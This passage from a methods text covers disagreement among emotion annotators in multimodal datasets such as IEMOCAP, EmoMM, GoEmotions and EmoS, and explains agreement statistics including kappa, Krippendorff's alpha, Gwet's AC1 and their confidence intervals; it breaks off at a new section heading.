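IEMOCAP, a widely used collection of acted English dialogue, has emotion labels from three annotators for each utterance. Larsen, Das and colleagues (2026) reanalysed it in *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* and found that all the annotators agreed on only about 20% of utterances. Nearly 25% had no clear majority label.

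Larsen and colleagues also ran three ready-made emotion classifiers, one each for the transcript, the audio and the face. All three gave the same label on just 4.18% of utterances, and they gave three different labels on 54%. Larsen and colleagues take this as evidence that the perception of emotion depends heavily on the modality. However, these figures measure agreement between classifiers rather than people. Nobody labelled the transcripts, voices and faces separately, as the students did for UniC.

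The three classifiers differ in design and in which emotions they favour. The text classifier often defaults to "neutral", while the audio classifier tends to predict sadness and anger and has no "disgust" category. All three are also inaccurate, with weighted F1 scores against the annotators' labels of 0.366 for text, 0.332 for audio and 0.395 for the face, where 1 is perfect. If we read those scores roughly as the chance of a correct answer and assume independent errors, all three would be right on about 5% of utterances (0.366 × 0.332 × 0.395 ≈ 0.048). Weak, unrelated classifiers could therefore agree this rarely even if every actor's words, voice and face expressed the same emotion. The closest human figure is the 25.5% from the UniC pilot, though it concerns sentiment scores and not named emotions.

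### Setting the conflicting clips apart

A benchmark with a label for each modality can separate out the clips whose modalities conflict. EmoMM contains 4,000 clips, half English and half Chinese, with sentiment labels for the text, the sound, the silent video and the whole clip. A clip belongs to the aligned set if the labels for all three modalities point the same way as the whole-clip label, and otherwise to the conflict set. A clip can be in the conflict set even when annotators agree, for example if they all find the words positive but the face and the whole clip negative.

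In practice, the two kinds of disagreement are harder to separate. For the English half of EmoMM, five new annotators labelled the separate modalities, with a kappa of about 0.54. The whole-clip labels came from the original dataset, and Sun and colleagues converted them from a different scale. Some of the apparent conflicts may therefore be differences between two groups of annotators. For the Chinese half, Sun and colleagues deliberately picked 1,000 conflicting clips, so EmoMM cannot be used to estimate how common conflict is.

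Models had to place each clip in one of five classes from negative to positive:

| Model | Accuracy, aligned clips | Accuracy, conflicting clips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.85% | 56.23% |
| VITA-1.5 | 53.05% | 47.80% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.09% | 46.47% |
| Video-SALMONN 2 | 49.05% | 41.25% |

Two other models scored between 23% and 28% on both sets, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

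Sun and colleagues estimated each modality's contribution by averaging the accuracy it adds across all combinations of the others. Text, sound and video contributed about equally on aligned clips, but video's share fell from 33.3% to 20.8% on conflicting ones. On clips where exactly one modality contradicted the whole-clip label, models were right 86% of the time when text matched the label and 71% when video did. Sun and colleagues attribute this gap partly to the amount of data in a video, much of it background. Adding video to text and sound lowered accuracy, but it raised accuracy once they masked everything except the person.

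They treat the preference for text as a bias to correct, and the masking result supports them. But the UniC students' whole-clip labels also followed the text most closely, so relying on text is not in itself a mistake. A model that does so loses points on clips where the annotators went with the face. People may well disagree more about those clips too, so some of the 4 to 8 points that the models in the table lose may reflect label uncertainty. If a second panel labelled the whole clips in both sets, its agreement with the recorded labels would show how much.

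### When another modality helps

Whether an added modality raises agreement depends partly on what people are asked to rate. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that people rating the same material agreed more about sentiment when they used transcripts, and more about arousal (how intense the emotion is) when they used video.

Annotators may also need more than the words to recognize sarcasm. Scott and colleagues collected 214 statements from German satirical television and had three people label each one from sound and picture together. Other annotators labeled the 155 statements on which those three were unanimous, each using only one modality. Agreement was 0.68 from the sound, 0.53 from the text and 0.31 from the silent video. Labels from the sound also matched the unanimous labels best, with text close behind. Over all 214 statements, sound and picture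 together gave a kappa of 0.623, only slightly above the 0.594 for single modalities.

Text labels are not always the closest match to the whole-clip labels, either. They were the closest in EmoMM's English half, at 0.80 on a scale where 1 means identical. In the Chinese half, sound labels were the closest at 0.89 and text labels the furthest at 0.83. The two halves differ in source, selection and annotators as well as language, so this may not reflect a difference between English and Chinese speakers.

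Adding modalities therefore has no fixed effect on agreement. It tends to raise agreement when the new modality supplies necessary evidence that the others lack, such as the scene around a dog. It can lower agreement when most people can already answer from the words, and the voice and face add cues that each person weighs differently, as in the UniC reviews. Training can reduce this disagreement by teaching annotators to weigh the cues alike, though other teams may weigh them differently. A benchmark team can measure how each modality affects agreement in its own data by having separate groups label a sample of items with and without it.

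## Categories that overlap

Two annotators can interpret the same evidence in the same way and still record different labels because two categories fit the clip. The Ghent students who labelled UniC noted a second emotion for 27% of whole clips. If the form had allowed only one emotion, they would have had to choose between the two, and different students might have chosen differently.

An item can belong to two categories at once. A tenant who finds sewage in the bath, for example, can look both angry and disgusted. *Dynamic multimodal expressions support inference of both presence and relative salience* (Israelsson, Sandberg and colleagues, 2026) tests whether viewers can see such mixtures. Actors portrayed every pairing of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness with their faces, bodies and wordless sounds, and 43 viewers chose two of the five emotions for each of 180 clips. They picked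 both intended emotions 55% of the time, compared with 10% expected from guessing. For clips with equal parts of anger and disgust, the figure was 64%. The result shows that viewers can perceive two emotions in one clip, but it does not show how often ordinary footage contains such mixtures, because the actors mixed the emotions on purpose.

Other pairs of categories have a vague boundary. Annoyance shades into anger, and there is no rule for when a raised voice goes from annoyed to angry. Ana may write "annoyance" and Ben "anger" even though they noticed the same things, because they draw the line in different places.

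One category can also contain another. An earlier list of 32 emotions included both "angry" and "furious", which is one reason *EmplifAI* (2026), a dataset of Japanese medical dialogues, uses a different list. A furious speaker is also angry, so the label "angry" is correct for that speaker but less specific. The usual comparison of labels still counts it as a plain disagreement with "furious".

If annotators may choose several categories, their choices give some indication of which kind of overlap is present. The same person will often tick both categories when both are true of an item, while different people will tend to pick different categories when the boundary between them is vague.

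### Emotions in a Hemingway novel

*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) bases its analysis on this contrast. It uses labels from *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Öhman and Koufakou, 2026) for Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, divided into 1,677 passages of about a sentence each. Three research assistants read the whole novel, then labelled the passages in order. They could give each passage up to three of eight emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust), choose "no emotion", or write in a word of their own. Annotator 2 labelled only 184 passages with at least one emotion, while annotator 1 labelled 1,593 and annotator 3 labelled 1,369, usually with two or more.

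Annotators 1 and 3 entered the same emotion first for 42% of passages and shared at least one emotion for 62%. In the other 20%, their answers overlap, but comparing only first labels would count them as disagreeing. Some of that overlap is luck, because more labels mean more chances of a match. Two people who each picked two of the eight emotions at random would share at least one 46% of the time but match on the first only 12.5% of the time.

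To find out which emotions went together, Öhman and colleagues calculated *lift*, the observed rate of choosing two categories together divided by the rate expected if the choices were unrelated. Across two annotators:

lift = (how often annotator 3 chooses B where annotator 1 chose A) ÷ (how often annotator 3 chooses B overall)

Suppose annotator 3 chooses disgust for 10% of all passages, but for 24% of the passages that annotator 1 labelled as angry. The lift is the ratio of these rates, 2.4. A lift of 1 means that annotator 1's choice doesn't help predict annotator 3's, and a lift below 1 means that the second emotion is rarer than usual where the first appears. Lift within one annotator is the rate at which that person gives both emotions to a passage, divided by the product of the person's separate rates for the two. An *overlap matrix* is a grid of the lifts for every pair of categories.

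| Pair | Annotator 1 chose the first emotion, annotator 3 the second | Annotator 1 chose the second emotion, annotator 3 the first | Both chosen by annotator 1 | Both chosen by annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, disgust | 2.41 | 1.56 | 2.31 | 1.24 |
| Fear, anticipation | 1.52 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Anger and disgust have a lift above 1 in every column. When one annotator saw anger, the other was more likely than usual to see disgust, and each annotator also tended to give both labels to the same passage. Öhman and colleagues point out that the two emotions are neighbours on the psychologist Robert Plutchik's wheel of eight emotions, where they combine into contempt. Making annotators choose between the two would separate them more sharply than these annotators did.

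Fear and anticipation show a different pattern. Where annotator 1 chose fear, annotator 3 chose anticipation about 1.5 times as often as usual, but each annotator gave both labels to the same passage less often than their separate rates predict. Öhman and colleagues conclude that the two labels are rival readings of the same passage. One reader sees an approaching danger as frightening, and another sees it as something the character expects.

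The evidence that fear and anticipation overlap is thinner than the evidence for anger and disgust. The cross-annotator lift is high in only one direction. Annotator 3 apparently uses "anticipation" for some of what annotator 1 calls fear, but not the reverse. This suggests a lasting difference between the two annotators rather than passages that any reader might take either way. Several other pairs had a lift as high, including anger and sadness at 1.85.

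The limit of three labels also lowers the within-annotator figures. Someone who always picks two of eight emotions at random chooses each emotion 25% of the time, so if the choices were independent, any given pair would appear 6.25% of the time. But there are 28 possible pairs, so each appears 3.6% of the time, a lift of 0.57. With the mix of one, two and three labels that annotators 1 and 3 used, and equally common emotions, random choice would give a lift of roughly 0.72 to 0.74. The observed lifts of 0.88 and 0.80 are higher than that, so they do not show that the annotators avoided combining fear with anticipation. The evidence for rival readings is mostly that they combined the two far less readily than annotator 1 combined anger with disgust.

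A list of emotions can completely hide agreement between annotators. For one passage, Annotator 1 chose anticipation and fear, while Annotator 3 left the first field empty and wrote in "pessimism", which Öhman and Koufakou say is arguably a blend of the two. The analysis excludes written-in words, so the two answers count as having no overlap.

Annotator 2's blank fields caused a different problem. When Öhman and colleagues counted blanks as "emotion absent", this annotator's agreement with the other two was about 0.08, where 1 is perfect. On the 184 passages that annotator 2 did label, it was 0.38 to 0.39. But agreement between annotators 1 and 3 also rose on those passages, from 0.38 to 0.49, so annotator 2 had picked passages that were easier to agree on, and the higher figures do not correct the lower ones.

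Vote shares alone cannot distinguish these situations. In the following example from Öhman and colleagues, fear gets two votes out of three and anticipation gets one, whichever way the votes arise:

| What happened | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person saw both emotions | fear and anticipation | fear | no emotion |
| Two people read the passage differently | fear | fear | anticipation |
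| One person did not answer | fear and anticipation | fear | blank, counted as "no" |

A majority vote returns "fear" in all three cases. A soft label keeps the two shares but does not show who chose what. Telling the cases apart requires each annotator's answers, with blanks kept separate from "no emotion".

### Annotators who merge neighbouring emotions and annotators who split them

Three people are too few to show whether annotators generally differ in where they place boundaries, so Öhman and colleagues turned to GoEmotions, a large set of Reddit comments for which 82 annotators could choose any of 27 emotions or "neutral". They first compared how many labels each annotator gave with how many other people gave the same comments. Half of the 76 annotators with enough data were within about 0.1 labels per comment of the others. The annotator furthest above the others gave 1.9 more labels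 per comment, and the next gave 0.7 more.

Annotators who choose many labels will often choose two neighbouring ones, whatever they think about the boundary between them. Öhman and colleagues corrected for this before examining six pairs: anger and annoyance, fear and nervousness, joy and excitement, sadness and grief, gratitude and admiration, and surprise and realization. Even after the correction, some annotators merged a pair, choosing both emotions together more often than expected from how many labels they chose overall, while others split it. The same person could merge one pair and split another, so annotators can't be placed on a single scale from "merger" to "splitter".

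Some of this scatter must be chance, since even annotators with identical definitions would not produce identical rates. Öhman and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not prove any annotator has a stable personal definition. A stronger test would be to calculate each annotator's tendency on half of the comments and check whether it predicts their tendency on the other half.

Their third dataset, BRIGHTER, avoids the problem of limited labels because each rater scored a text on all six emotions, from 0 (absent) to 3. It has 5,655 English texts, each rated by 5 to 30 people. Happiness and social warmth had a lift of 2.50 within one person's ratings, while anger and happiness had 0.19. Unlike a tick-box, the ratings also separate whether an emotion is present from how strong it is. On a measure of how evenly people split over presence, fear or anxiety scored 0.457 and anger 0.222. Among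 those who did see an emotion, disagreement about its strength was similar for all six, from 0.166 for happiness to 0.217 for sadness. The two measures use different scales, so the figures don't show which kind of disagreement was larger. Öhman and colleagues conclude that people can disagree about whether an emotion is present without differing much over its strength once they see it.

All three datasets contain only text, so their annotators had no face or voice that could suggest a second emotion or rule one out. A video team therefore cannot use these lift values to determine which of its own categories overlap, but it could calculate lift values from its own annotators' answers.

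### The same overlap in video

For video, the best evidence comes from having the same people label the same clips in two ways. In *SeedBERT*, Sampath, Lin and Morency (2023) had five crowd workers answer three questions about each of 500 clips from a collection of YouTube film reviews. The workers agreed well on whether the speaker showed any emotion (kappa 0.744). When they had to pick the emotion "most present" from a list of six, kappa fell to 0.410. When they could select every emotion present, it was 0.710.

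Sampath and colleagues infer that annotators can recognise the same emotions and still differ over which one matters most. The two lower figures aren't quite comparable, because 0.410 is for a single choice among six options, while 0.710 is an average over six yes-or-no questions that gives rare and common emotions equal weight. But the gap is wide, and it can't be explained by a change of annotators, because the same people produced both figures.

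For another 60 clips, Sampath and colleagues had annotators highlight the words in the transcript that led them to their main emotion. In one clip, a reviewer calls some action scenes "a lot better" than the "slop" in a typical film by another director. Two annotators chose happiness and highlighted the praise. Two chose anger and one chose disgust, and all three highlighted the insult. Happiness and anger therefore both fit the clip, but at different moments. The annotators who chose anger or disgust were labeling the same moment, and the highlighting cannot show whether they thought both emotions applied or drew the line between the two differently.

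Sampath and colleagues first tried transcripts alone and got poor agreement on every question. In UniC, by contrast, transcripts produced the highest agreement on emotion.

Video annotators also differ in how many labels they give. In *EmoS*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) relabelled 4,403 Chinese clips from the second version of CH-SIMS and 5,000 English ones from the sitcom *Friends*. Three people labelled each clip with as many of the 28 GoEmotions categories as they wanted, or "unsure". The twelve annotators worked in four teams of three, and their averages ranged from about 1.25 to 2.31 labels per clip. Guo and colleagues describe four styles: splitting a feeling into several components, naming only the dominant one, falling back on "neutral" or "unsure", and favouring social and cognitive labels such as "caring" or "confusion".

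The three members of a team gave exactly the same set of labels for about 8% to 31% of clips. Exact matching is a strict test when some annotators tick more labels than others. If Ana ticks only "anger" for every angry clip and Ben ticks both "anger" and "disgust", they never match exactly on those clips, even though Ben ticks every label that Ana does. Guo and colleagues attribute the low figures largely to teams that mix annotators who tick many labels with annotators who tick few.

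Their data only partly fit that explanation. On the *Friends* clips, the team with the most generous annotator (averaging 2.31 labels, against about 1.5 for the other two) matched on 9% of clips, while a team whose annotators had similar averages matched on 31%. But on the Chinese clips, the team with the wider spread of averages (1.25 to 1.93) matched on 24%, and the team with the narrower spread (1.41 to 1.84) on only 8%. The four teams labelled different clips, so differences in difficulty may explain some of this. The choice of labels matters as well as the number. In the team that matched on 8%, one annotator mostly answered "neutral" or "unsure", while another favoured "disapproval", "confusion" and "caring".

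### What merging two categories does to agreement

If annotators keep confusing anger with disgust, a team can merge the two into one category. Whether that fixes the labels depends on which categories the disagreements fall between, and the agreement figure for the original list does not show this.

Suppose Ana and Ben label the same 100 clips as joy, anger or disgust. Each uses joy for 40 clips, anger for 30 and disgust for 30, and they agree on 80 clips. If they had guessed at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 34% of the clips (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²). Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over guessing they achieved, which is (0.80 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34) = 0.70. The next section explains where this formula comes from.

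In one scenario, all 20 disagreements are between anger and disgust. In another, 8 are between anger and disgust, 6 between joy and anger, and 6 between joy and disgust. Kappa is 0.70 in both. After the team merges anger and disgust, chance agreement is 52% (0.4² + 0.6²). In the first scenario, no disagreements remain, so kappa is 1. In the second, 12 remain, so agreement is 88% and kappa is (0.88 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.75.

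| Where the 20 disagreements lie | Kappa, three categories | Kappa after merging anger and disgust | Kappa after merging joy and disgust |
|---|---|---|---|
| All anger against disgust | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Spread over all three pairs | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

In the first version, Ana and Ben agree on joy and disagree only about the boundary between the other two categories. In the second, merging those two removes less than half of the disagreements, and the team still has to find out why its annotators confuse joy with anger.

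The last column shows a merger that makes no sense and lowers kappa. Merging categories cannot lower raw agreement, because people who chose the same category still agree afterwards, but it can lower kappa because the agreement expected by chance also rises. Warrens (2010) gives the general result in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*. A team that tries mergers until kappa improves will therefore find one, even if the categories are unrelated.

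If annotators have only one category to choose from, they agree perfectly, but their labels distinguish nothing. In *Canonical Procedural Actions*, Li, Li and Cheng (2026) tested a version of this with labels for what AI customer-service agents do in each step of a conversation. Two separate runs of a language model applied 24 labels with an overlap of 0.982, which rose to 0.986 when the researchers merged all the labels into one. They conclude that high agreement is not evidence that a list of labels draws useful distinctions.

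Merging two categories makes sense when the boundary between them is vague and the benchmark doesn't need it, as with annoyance and anger in a benchmark that only has to separate hostile clips from friendly ones. It works poorly when both categories are true of the same item, because it discards a distinction that annotators could make. For example, a benchmark that combines anger and disgust into one category cannot show that a model never recognises disgust. A team that merges categories after labelling can reverse the decision if it keeps the original labels, but it cannot recover the distinction from the labels if annotators only saw the merged category.

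### Several labels, rankings, hierarchies and "unsure"

Allowing several labels is the obvious remedy when two categories both apply, and the results from SeedBERT support it. For the memes discussed earlier, it would let Carla tick both "smears" and "appeal to (strong) emotions". The main drawback is that an empty box becomes hard to interpret. Ana may have left "disgust" blank because she saw none, because she saw too little to mention, or because she stopped after the first label that fitted.

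People who are allowed to choose several labels may still choose only about one. In *MultiEmo-Bench* (Chen, Furusawa and colleagues, 2026), 20 crowd workers per image chose every emotion that the picture made them feel, or "none of the above". Across 10,344 images, each worker chose an average of only 1.15 emotions per image. The variety came from combining the choices of 20 people. Two or more emotions tied for first place on 9.3% of the images, and the top emotion had more than ten votes on only 47%.

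Even so, asking an open question changed many labels. The images came from two older datasets in which annotators saw one suggested emotion per image and said whether they felt it. A person can say yes to "anger" while feeling more fear, and images with the old label "anger" received on average 4.8 votes for anger and 7.2 for fear. The emotion with the most votes matched the old label for only 48% of the images. Chen and colleagues chose about half of the images because at least one AI model had disputed the label, so this figure overstates the problem in the older datasets.

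Accepting several answers also makes a test easier. GPT-5 scored 51.1% when Chen and colleagues accepted any of the tied emotions as correct, and 47.9% when they picked one of the tied emotions at random as the correct answer. Scores under the two rules are not comparable, even though the images and votes are the same.

Asking a yes-or-no question for each category removes the doubt about empty boxes, because the annotator has to answer every one. BRIGHTER does this for six emotions. Long lists make it a lot of work. EmoS has 28 categories, 9,403 clips and three annotators, so it would need almost 790,000 decisions.

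Ranking the emotions, or marking which is stronger, keeps more information than just ticking them and yields a main emotion for the usual scoring. However, annotators must then answer the question on which the SeedBERT annotators disagreed most. In some of the clips that Israelsson and colleagues used, the actors had made one emotion stronger than the other. Viewers who had to choose two emotions found the right pair for about 51% of these clips, and the right pair in the right order for 32%. So when they found the right pair, they also ordered it correctly a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A second group, who could rate as many emotions as they liked, did no better at ordering. Some of the errors may be the actors' fault, since "right" here means what the actor intended.

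Lachmann, Israelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not all Blends are Equal*, turned recordings from the same project into a benchmark of 3,050 clips. The best models identified exactly the intended emotions in 33% of test clips. On the mixed clips, models also had to judge which emotion was stronger or whether the two were equal, and the best reached 18%. Human viewers were themselves close to chance at judging which emotion was stronger, so a low score on that part is weak evidence of how well a model understands emotion.

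A hierarchy works best when one category contains another. In *Context-Aware Academic Emotion Dataset and Benchmark* (2025), five annotators labelled videos of students as "engaged" or "distracted", while five others chose among enjoyment, neutrality, confusion, fatigue and distraction. The scheme places the first four of these under "engaged", so two people who choose "confusion" and "fatigue" still agree at the upper level. The team could also check each clip's fine label against its coarse one. But annotators may disagree with how the scheme groups the categories; many teachers, for example, would hesitate to call a visibly exhausted student engaged.

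Hierarchies and multiple labels also complicate the agreement figures, because standard kappas assume that each annotator puts each item into exactly one category. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) presents a version that allows for both. It equals Fleiss' kappa, a common coefficient for more than two annotators, when the categories are equally weighted, mutually exclusive and not hierarchical. Otherwise, the result depends on how much weight the team chooses to give each category.

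An "unsure" option doesn't remove overlap between categories, but it keeps forced guesses out of the data. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible digit in an image. The paper cites earlier evidence that the option does not encourage careless answers and that annotators use it on items that are also hard for models. Digits usually have a right answer, though, and with emotions, use of the option may depend as much on the annotator as on the item. In GoEmotions, where annotators could mark a comment as "very unclear", some never did and one did for about 12.6% of the comments.

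"Unsure" can also inflate agreement. Going by Guo and colleagues' percentages, all three annotators matched exactly on roughly 1,100 of the *Friends* clips, but the reported count without "unsure" is 686. Clips that all three marked "unsure" would explain such a gap, but on those clips the annotators agree about how hard the clip is, not about what it shows. A team that offers "unsure" should therefore report agreement with and without it, and how often each annotator used it.

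## What agreement statistics measure and what they miss

An agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same annotators would have agreed by chance. The common coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate that rate.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, considers it a useful baseline. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons not to compare it across projects. Two people who label at random agree on half of the items if there are two equally likely categories, but on only a third if there are three. Chance agreement also rises when one category dominates. If two people label at random, each using one label 95% of the time and another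 5% of the time, they will match on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

Chance-corrected coefficients subtract this luck:

coefficient = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the annotators' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A negative result means the annotators agreed less often than chance would predict.

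Calculating Pₑ requires an assumption about how annotators guess. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two annotators sort 100 remarks into statements and requests for information. They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, so Pₒ is 0.70. One annotator labels 30 remarks as statements and the other labels 40.

| Coefficient | Assumption about guessing | Pₑ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Each category is equally likely | 0.500 | 0.400 |
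| Scott's pi | Both annotators follow the pooled shares (35% statements) | 0.545 | 0.341 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator follows their own shares (30% and 40% statements) | 0.540 | 0.348 |

*Cohen's kappa* is the best known of the three. It calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own label shares, so a consistent difference in how often two people use a label can raise it slightly. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 80 of 100 images, 40 of them harmful and 40 harmless. If each calls 10 of the other 20 images harmful, kappa is 0.60. If Ben calls all 20 harmful and Ana calls none of them harmful, Pₑ falls from 0.50 to 0.48 and kappa rises to 0.62, although they still agree on 80 images. Scott's pi is 0.60 in both cases. The gap is usually small, but Artstein and Poesio note earlier work in which the same data fell above a common threshold with one method and below it with the other.

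### More annotators, missing labels, scales and sets

With three or more annotators, some may agree on an item while others do not. *Fleiss' kappa* therefore counts pairs of annotators. For item *i*, the observed agreement is the share of pairs that match:

Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) ÷ [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of annotators and nᵢⱼ is the number who chose category *j*. On the rent meme, Ben and Carla chose the same category and Ana chose a different one, so Pᵢ is one third.

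Suppose the three of them label ten memes. All three choose "harmful" for two memes and "not harmful" for five, and they split two to one in favour of "harmful" on the other three. The average Pᵢ is (7 × 1 + 3 × ⅓) ÷ 10 = 0.80, although all three agree on only 70% of the memes. Of the 30 labels, 12 are "harmful", so Pₑ is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.58. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, because it calculates chance agreement from all annotators' pooled labels. It also requires the same number of labels for every item, and crowdsourced data often don't meet that requirement.

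*Krippendorff's alpha* removes that requirement and starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between two labels for the same item. Dₑ is the average distance between any two labels in the data, regardless of item. For plain categories, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they do not. In the ten-meme example, Dₒ is 0.20. The 30 labels form 435 possible pairs, of which 12 × 18 = 216 combine "harmful" with "not harmful", so Dₑ is 0.497 and alpha is 0.60. Alpha is slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa because it never pairs a label with itself, but the difference becomes negligible in large datasets. James describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two annotators label everything, but alpha is closer to Scott's pi because it pools their labels.

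Alpha can use any item with at least two labels. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example in which four people judge 12 items and leave 7 of the 48 cells empty. One item has a single label, which is dropped because it cannot form a pair. The other 40 labels count equally, so an item with four labels has more weight than one with two. Observed disagreement (Dₒ) is 0.20, expected disagreement (Dₑ) is 0.78 and alpha is 0.743. Alpha does not account for why labels are missing. The annotator who labelled only 184 passages of the Hemingway novel had picked ones that were easier to agree on, and treating the blanks as missing would not correct for that.

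The distance can also reflect the order or spacing of a scale. On a harm scale from 0 to 4, a 3 and a 4 are closer than a 0 and a 4. The *interval* version of alpha uses the squared difference between two ratings, so those distances are 1 and 16. The *ordinal* version uses only the order of the values, and two values are further apart if more of the labels lie between them. Krippendorff's example gives 0.743 when the five values are treated as names, 0.815 when they are treated as ranks and 0.849 when they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. Three quarters of the disagreements in the example are between neighbouring values, compared with about half expected by chance, so the versions that count these disagreements as smaller give higher results. A team should choose the distance according to what its scale means, before it sees the results.

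For multi-label tasks, the distance has to compare sets of labels. The Jaccard distance is 1 minus the shared fraction, which is the number of labels both annotators used divided by the number that either used. *MASI*, which documentation on the software archive MetaCPAN credits to R. Passonneau, multiplies the shared fraction by a second factor before subtracting the result from 1. That factor is 1 if the two sets are identical, ⅔ if one contains the other, ⅓ if they only partly overlap and 0 if they have nothing in common. For the rent meme, Ana ticked "smears", Ben ticked "smears" and "transfer", and Carla ticked "smears" and "appeal to (strong) emotions".

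| Pair | Distance if only identical sets match | Jaccard distance | MASI distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Ana and Carla | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Ben and Carla | 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

MASI distances are never smaller than Jaccard distances, but alpha is not necessarily lower with MASI, because the expected disagreement grows too. When two annotators both tick nothing, the Jaccard fraction is zero divided by zero, so a team has to decide whether to count such pairs as agreement. On a long list of rare techniques, this decision can change alpha considerably.

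### When one category is rare

When harmful images are a small minority, as they often are, the coefficients can drop sharply even if percentage agreement stays the same. For example, Ana and Ben could label two collections of 100 images and agree on 80 in each, yet have a much lower coefficient for the collection where harmful images are rare.

| | Balanced collection | Collection with few harmful images |
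|---|---|---|
| Both say "harmful" | 40 | 2 |
| Both say "harmless" | 40 | 78 |
| Only Ana says "harmful" | 10 | 10 |
| Only Ben says "harmful" | 10 | 10 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Agreement on "harmful" | 80% | 17% |
| Agreement on "harmless" | 80% | 89% |

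In the second collection, each annotator labels 12% of the images harmful, so the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) is 0.12² + 0.88² = 0.789. Observed agreement is 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.789) ÷ (1 − 0.789) = 0.05. James rates alpha as less sensitive to imbalance than kappa, but here alpha falls just as far.

Critics see this as a flaw because kappa can change even if the annotators' accuracy stays the same. Suppose Ana and Ben each label any image correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 82% of images in any collection, but kappa is 0.64 if half of the images are harmful and 0.25 if 5% are. A benchmark maker who collects equal numbers of harmful and harmless memes will therefore report a higher kappa than one who samples memes as they occur online, even with the same two annotators and guidelines.

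Defenders of kappa can reply that agreement on the rare category is poor. In the table, when one annotator calls an image from the second collection harmful, the other agrees only 17% of the time, hardly more than the 12% expected by chance. The annotators who are right 90% of the time also agree poorly on the rare category. If 5% of the images are harmful, each of them calls 14% harmful, and about two thirds of those are harmless. People who are good enough for a balanced collection may make too many errors to pick out rare cases, which is mostly what a benchmark of harmful images needs them to do.

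*Gwet's AC1* uses a different estimate of chance:

Pₑ = Σₖ πₖ(1 − πₖ) ÷ (K − 1)

K is the number of categories and πₖ is the share of all labels that went to category *k*. With two categories, AC1's Pₑ is largest when the categories are equally common and shrinks towards zero as one of them takes over, while kappa's Pₑ grows towards one. AC1 is therefore 0.75 for the second collection. James reports that some recent studies with very unbalanced labels give AC1 alongside kappa.

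AC1 can be high even when annotators label at random. The two people who do so and use one label 95% of the time match on 90.5% of items. AC1's Pₑ is 0.095, so AC1 is about 0.90, while kappa is correctly 0. For a rare category, kappa's low value is the better warning. But no single coefficient shows that agreement is poor on "harmful" and not on "harmless".

Agreement for each category shows this. For "harmful", it is twice the number of images that both annotators called harmful, divided by the total number of "harmful" labels, or 4 ÷ 24 in the second collection. Readers can calculate any of the coefficients from these two percentages and the table of counts, but they cannot recover the counts from kappa alone.

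### How precise an agreement figure is

Another 100 images from the same source would give a somewhat different kappa. A simple formula estimates the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation:

SE ≈ √[Pₒ(1 − Pₒ) ÷ n] ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

For the balanced collection, n is 100 and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) ÷ 0.5 = 0.08. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.44 to 0.76. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes 400 images.

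The simple formula treats Pₑ as known, which makes it unreliable when one category is rare. For the second collection, it gives a standard error of 0.19. A fuller formula, which allows for variation in how often each annotator uses each category, gives 0.11, with an interval from about −0.17 to 0.27. Only 22 of the 100 images in that collection received a "harmful" label from anyone, so the data contain little information about how well people agree on harm.

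Alpha has no equally simple formula that covers every distance and pattern of missing labels, so analysts often use the *bootstrap*. For a dataset of 100 images, a computer draws 100 images at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some images appear several times and others not at all. Each draw must take an image with all its labels, because labels for the same image are related. The computer calculates alpha for the new set and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of these alpha values form the interval. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) provides a free macro for two statistics programs that calculates alpha and its confidence limits.

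These intervals account only for the random choice of images. They treat the annotators as fixed, so an interval based on Ana and Ben does not show how well two other people would agree. James points out that a significance test is even less informative here, because it can show only that agreement is better than chance. A kappa of 0.10 can be statistically significant with enough images.

### Harm ratings from 17 people

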